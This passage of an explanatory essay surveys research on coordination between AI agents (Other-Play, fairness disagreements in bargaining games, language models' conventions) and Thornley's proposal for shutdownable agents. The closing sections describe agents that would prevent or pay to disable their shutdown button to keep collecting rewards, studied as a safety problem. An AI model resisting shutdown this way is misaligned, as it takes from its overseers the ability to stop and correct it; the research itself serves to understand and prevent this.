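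Treutlein and colleagues sometimes prefer not to break the tie. In another of their games, an extra task for one agent in a third round makes the two agents distinguishable. The policies that Other-Play favours use this difference to decide which agent changes levers after a failed first round. Treutlein and colleagues think this choice looks arbitrary and that both agents should randomize instead, even though randomizing scores lower under Other-Play. They suggest a stricter test, in which developers may share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or seeds, though they admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

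Recent work has returned to these problems. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which uses a cooking game, points out that Other-Play needs a list of the symmetries beforehand. These change with the layout of the kitchen, so up and down may be interchangeable in one layout but not in another. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) connects equal treatment of symmetric options with high entropy, which roughly means a lot of randomness in an agent's actions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still describes agents that may fail to cooperate although they differ only in their seeds, and varies the rewards at random to produce a diverse population of agents. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tests methods against changes in implementation details as well as seeds, which comes close to the stricter test.

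Researchers have also used Other-Play in games where agents' rewards can differ. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) simulates agents that guess between two answers and can get a reward for conforming. Such agents could all learn to make the same first guess before getting any information from their neighbours, which would make the simulation useless as a model of opinion. Swapping the two answers at random during training prevents this.

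*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) replaces the random network with a shared written text. In each run, a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) writes the players' policies as short programs. A critic then checks each policy against the shared text without seeing the other player's policy. Only the text can make the runs compatible, so it has to be specific enough for independent critics to enforce it in the same way. It serves as a convention, and a reader could at least see what the agents have agreed on.

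### Two machines with different ideas of fairness

The levers give both agents the same reward, so they have nothing to disagree about. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose developers want different outcomes, such as systems that two companies have each trained to negotiate for them. In the paper's simplest example, two agents get nothing unless they choose the same composer.

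| | Second agent: Bach | Second agent: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total, 5 instead of 4. Stravinsky gives the worse-off agent more, 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin that both agents can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, and the product of these is 4.5, compared with 4 for either composer. A reasonable principle supports each of these choices. But if one company trains its agent to maximize the total and the other trains its agent to put the worse-off agent first, the agents choose different composers and both get nothing.

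The researchers trained agents on repeated games. With a method that takes a principle of this kind as an input and punishes departures from it, separately trained agents usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse if they used the same principle and much worse if they used different ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, an agent sometimes mistook its partner's attempt at a fairer division for cheating and punished it.

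In a second method, LOLA, each agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns. LOLA takes no principle as an input, but separate runs still ended at different equilibria, so some pairs behaved as if they cared about the total and others as if they cared about equality. An observer could easily credit an agent from the second group with a sense of fairness, though its developers had given it none and another run might have produced an agent that seemed to care about the total.

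Stastny and colleagues improved cooperation by giving each agent a list of acceptable principles. When an agent detects that its partner is following a different principle, it picks again from its own list instead of punishing the partner. The agents then failed to coordinate only if their lists shared no principle. But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. Suppose each developer can choose either an agent that accepts both composers or one that insists on its own favourite. Suppose too that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either composer, leaving aside the rounds they lose before they settle.

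| | Second agent: flexible | Second agent: insistent |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First agent: insistent** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each developer does best to insist if the other's agent is flexible, and to be flexible otherwise. This game has the same structure as the one between the two drivers on the narrow road. Stastny and colleagues define higher-order norms, which govern how an agent moves between norms. They allow that agents may differ in these too.

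*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) suggests that buying systems from different developers still brings such problems. It tested models from several providers on games that include a milder version of the one above, in which the agents get 10 and 7 from one shared choice and 7 and 10 from the other. Each model also played with the payoffs swapped, to distinguish a preference for the payoffs from a preference for the label "A". The divergence on cooperation isn't necessarily about fairness, since models could also differ in what they expect a partner to do.

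### What language models fall back on

Language models learn from human writing, so they may settle such choices in some of the same ways people do. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and a group of people open questions, such as naming a letter or a city. In some cases, players only had to give a valid answer. In others, they had to give either the same answer as an unseen partner or a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

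| | People | Models paired with copies of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Trying to match** | 31% | 72% |
| **Trying to differ** | 3.5% | 27% |

When there was no reward for matching or differing, every model still gave the same answer as its copies much more often than people gave the same answer as one another. This helps a pair trying to match but hurts a pair trying to differ. Two players naming letters at random would match only about 4 percent of the time. The models' written reasoning often included the point that an obscure answer was best for differing, but copies that reason alike can arrive at the same obscure answer.

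The agreement therefore doesn't seem to come from a value. The models kept agreeing even when this lost them the reward, and increasing the randomness in their output reduced agreement in all three tasks. They weren't just repeating a habit either, since they agreed more when matching was rewarded and less when differing was. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy, or a person, changed its written reasoning substantially but had little effect on the results.

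An option's position on a list can also affect which one a model chooses. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, varying the order of the options. Models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious answer depended more on culture. More reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on a randomly ordered list. Two players can coordinate that way if they see the same list, but if the order differs for each of them, choosing the first option is no better than choosing at random.

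A short instruction to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans brought the models up to the human level or above it. An instruction to choose what was most salient to humans had little effect. So the models seem to have learned the relevant conventions without always using them. (The main analysis covers open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, and newer systems may behave differently.)

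Groups of models can also create their own conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly drew random pairs from a population of 24 copies of the same model. Each copy in a pair named one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. A copy saw only its own last five games and had no information that it belonged to a group. The program shuffled the letters every time, so the copies couldn't coordinate by position. With three of the four models, the whole population was using a single letter by the fifteenth round, while the fourth, Llama 2, took longer.

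Chance events early in a run helped decide which letter won, but some letters won far more often than others, even with models whose first choices showed no measurable bias. Llama 3.1, choosing between Q and M, began with M 50.8 percent of the time, which is within the range of chance. The asymmetry appeared after two failures. Copies that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while copies that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. If the model had treated the letters alike, as the symmetry proof requires of a rule based on payoffs, the two figures would have been equal.

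The letter M is worth no more than Q, so this bias isn't a value in any ordinary sense. Testing one copy on its first move wouldn't reveal the bias. The researchers also added copies that always used a rival letter. To overturn an established convention, these copies had to make up between 2 and 67 percent of the population, depending on the model and the letter. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact figures may no longer be typical.

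### Do models that refuse low offers value fairness?

Games about dividing money seem a better place to look for values. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which language models rejected low offers in the Ultimatum Game, as people do, unless they were told to act as purely rational maximizers. How closely the models resemble people depends on the model and the wording. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), 300 pairs of simulated people played ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9, while rejections rose to 19.0 percent in the seventh round and then dropped to about 2 percent.

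These rejections are weaker evidence of a value than a person's would be, because a language model has no use for the money it turns down. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) adds that a machine's rejection lacks the social meaning of a person's, because it doesn't enforce a norm. The models may also be reproducing what they have read. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that inducing sadness or disgust made most models reject more often, as it does with people, and suggests that they may have learned this from descriptions of such experiments in their training data.

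In a less well-known bargaining game, following a convention did better than pressing for more. Aharon and colleagues used a board on which two players each assign every disc to themselves or to the other player. If they agree about a disc, the player they assign it to gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Every division they agree on is an equilibrium. Playing against the recorded choices of students, GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a program that gives each disc to the nearer player. Instructing the model to be greedy lowered its average payoff slightly, from 28.53 to 27.32. Sharing by distance may look fair, and even a player who cares only about its own discs has a reason to do it if it expects the other player to.

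### An agent that has to leave the choice open

In all of these cases, developers want something to settle the choice, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a kind of agent that is safe only if nothing settles its choice.

An agent can better achieve almost any goal by staying switched on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents a theorem of Thornley's about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. According to the theorem, such an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably gets the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by backward induction, and that it doesn't care about interfering with the button as such.

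A useful agent that does neither must therefore have no preference between the two prospects. A tie would be too fragile, because one more good thing to do before or after shutdown would break it. Thornley instead proposes a preference gap, where the agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between a shorter run and a longer one.

Suppose an agent collects coins, and there is an even chance that someone will shut it down early. It can spend one coin to disable the shutdown button, which guarantees that it will run to the end.

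| | Coins if it stops early | Coins if it runs to the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves the button alone** | 2 | 6 |
| **Pays to disable the button** | 1 | 5 |

An agent that maximized expected coins would pay to disable the button, since it would get 5 for certain instead of an average of 4. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length, and in both columns paying leaves it a coin worse off. The argument depends on interference costing something, because if disabling the button were free, the agent would have no reason either to do it or to avoid it.

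Ordinary rewards would train the agent to prefer longer runs, because longer runs contain more coins. Thornley and his collaborators instead reward an agent for the share it collects of the coins available in a run of that length, and reduce the reward when it repeats a length within a series of runs. In a simplified version, the agent does two runs, collects everything it can, and doesn't remember the first run during the second. A full reward is 1, and repeating a length reduces it to 0.9. An agent that always chooses the longer run gets 1.9 in total. One that chooses between the two lengths at random, with equal probability, gets 1.95 on average, because it repeats a length only half the time.

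In small grid worlds, agents trained this way learned to collect coins effectively while choosing between lengths at random. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on testing how agents respond to shutdown, cites an April 2026 paper by Cullen, Garland and colleagues that extends the approach to other learning agents and to language models.

These results don't fully establish that the agents have a preference gap. The reward makes random choice the best policy, so an agent might learn to want even odds. In the grid world, it would behave just like an agent with a preference gap. But if its operators shut it down nine times out of ten, it would have a reason to interfere with the button. Language models raise the opposite difficulty, because without special training their choices among equally good answers are far from random. A model that always picked the longer run out of habit would be less worrying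 than one that gave something up to get it, so tests need to include cases where the longer run requires giving something up.

Gaps also cause problems with risk, as they did for Mira with her marbles and matchsticks. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that an agent with enough gaps can't satisfy both the independence axiom and negative dominance. Mira would violate negative dominance if she preferred the coin toss but preferred neither of its results. If Thornley's agent violated it, the agent might prefer a gamble that made a long run more likely, even though it had no preference between long and short runs. Thornley's theorem uses a weaker form of independence, so this is a problem for completing the design but doesn't refute the design.

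The main danger is that something else will decide between the policies the objective leaves equally good. If the agent also had a secondary preference for finishing its work, it would disable the button whenever that was free. If it cared enough about finishing to give up a coin, it would pay to disable the button. Even a rule of consistency could cause trouble. If the agent had already bought equipment that is useful only in a long run, Bradley's rule for the two boxes would have it go on to the long run to avoid wasting the purchase, although the rule doesn't treat long runs as better than short ones.

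A further value could also help, because the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares about leaving the button alone. Such an agent might prefer to keep running and still not interfere, as long as it cared more about leaving the button alone than about what it would gain by interfering. Its developers would then rely on the strength of that value instead of on a gap in its preferences.

### Can human values be attached to a maximizer?

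The lever games support the first half of Dacyn's conclusion. "Maximize this reward" doesn't fully specify an agent, since two developers can follow the instruction perfectly and produce agents that fail when paired. Somebody has to choose a training method and perhaps a tie-breaking rule, or leave the matter to chance. But these choices don't have to draw on human values. Other-Play adds an assumption about the partner, and the random network adds only a shared set of numbers. Values matter more when the two companies have to choose between the higher total and the more equal division, but even there, giving the agents different values causes them to fail.

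Language models learn from people's writing, which contains human ways of deciding as well as information about what people like. So they also don't fit the plan that the post attacked, in which developers first write down a utility function for human values and then attach it to a separate, purely rational agent. Learning from writing is closer to what Dacyn thought alignment would need, but it is unreliable. GPT-oss-120B, for example, can reason at length and then take the first option on a shuffled list.

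Thornley's proposal conflicts with the post more directly. If an agent always had a further value available, it would eventually find one that favoured a longer or shorter run, and it would no longer lack a preference between them. The grid-world agents are very simple, but they collect their coins and choose a run length at random without any such value.
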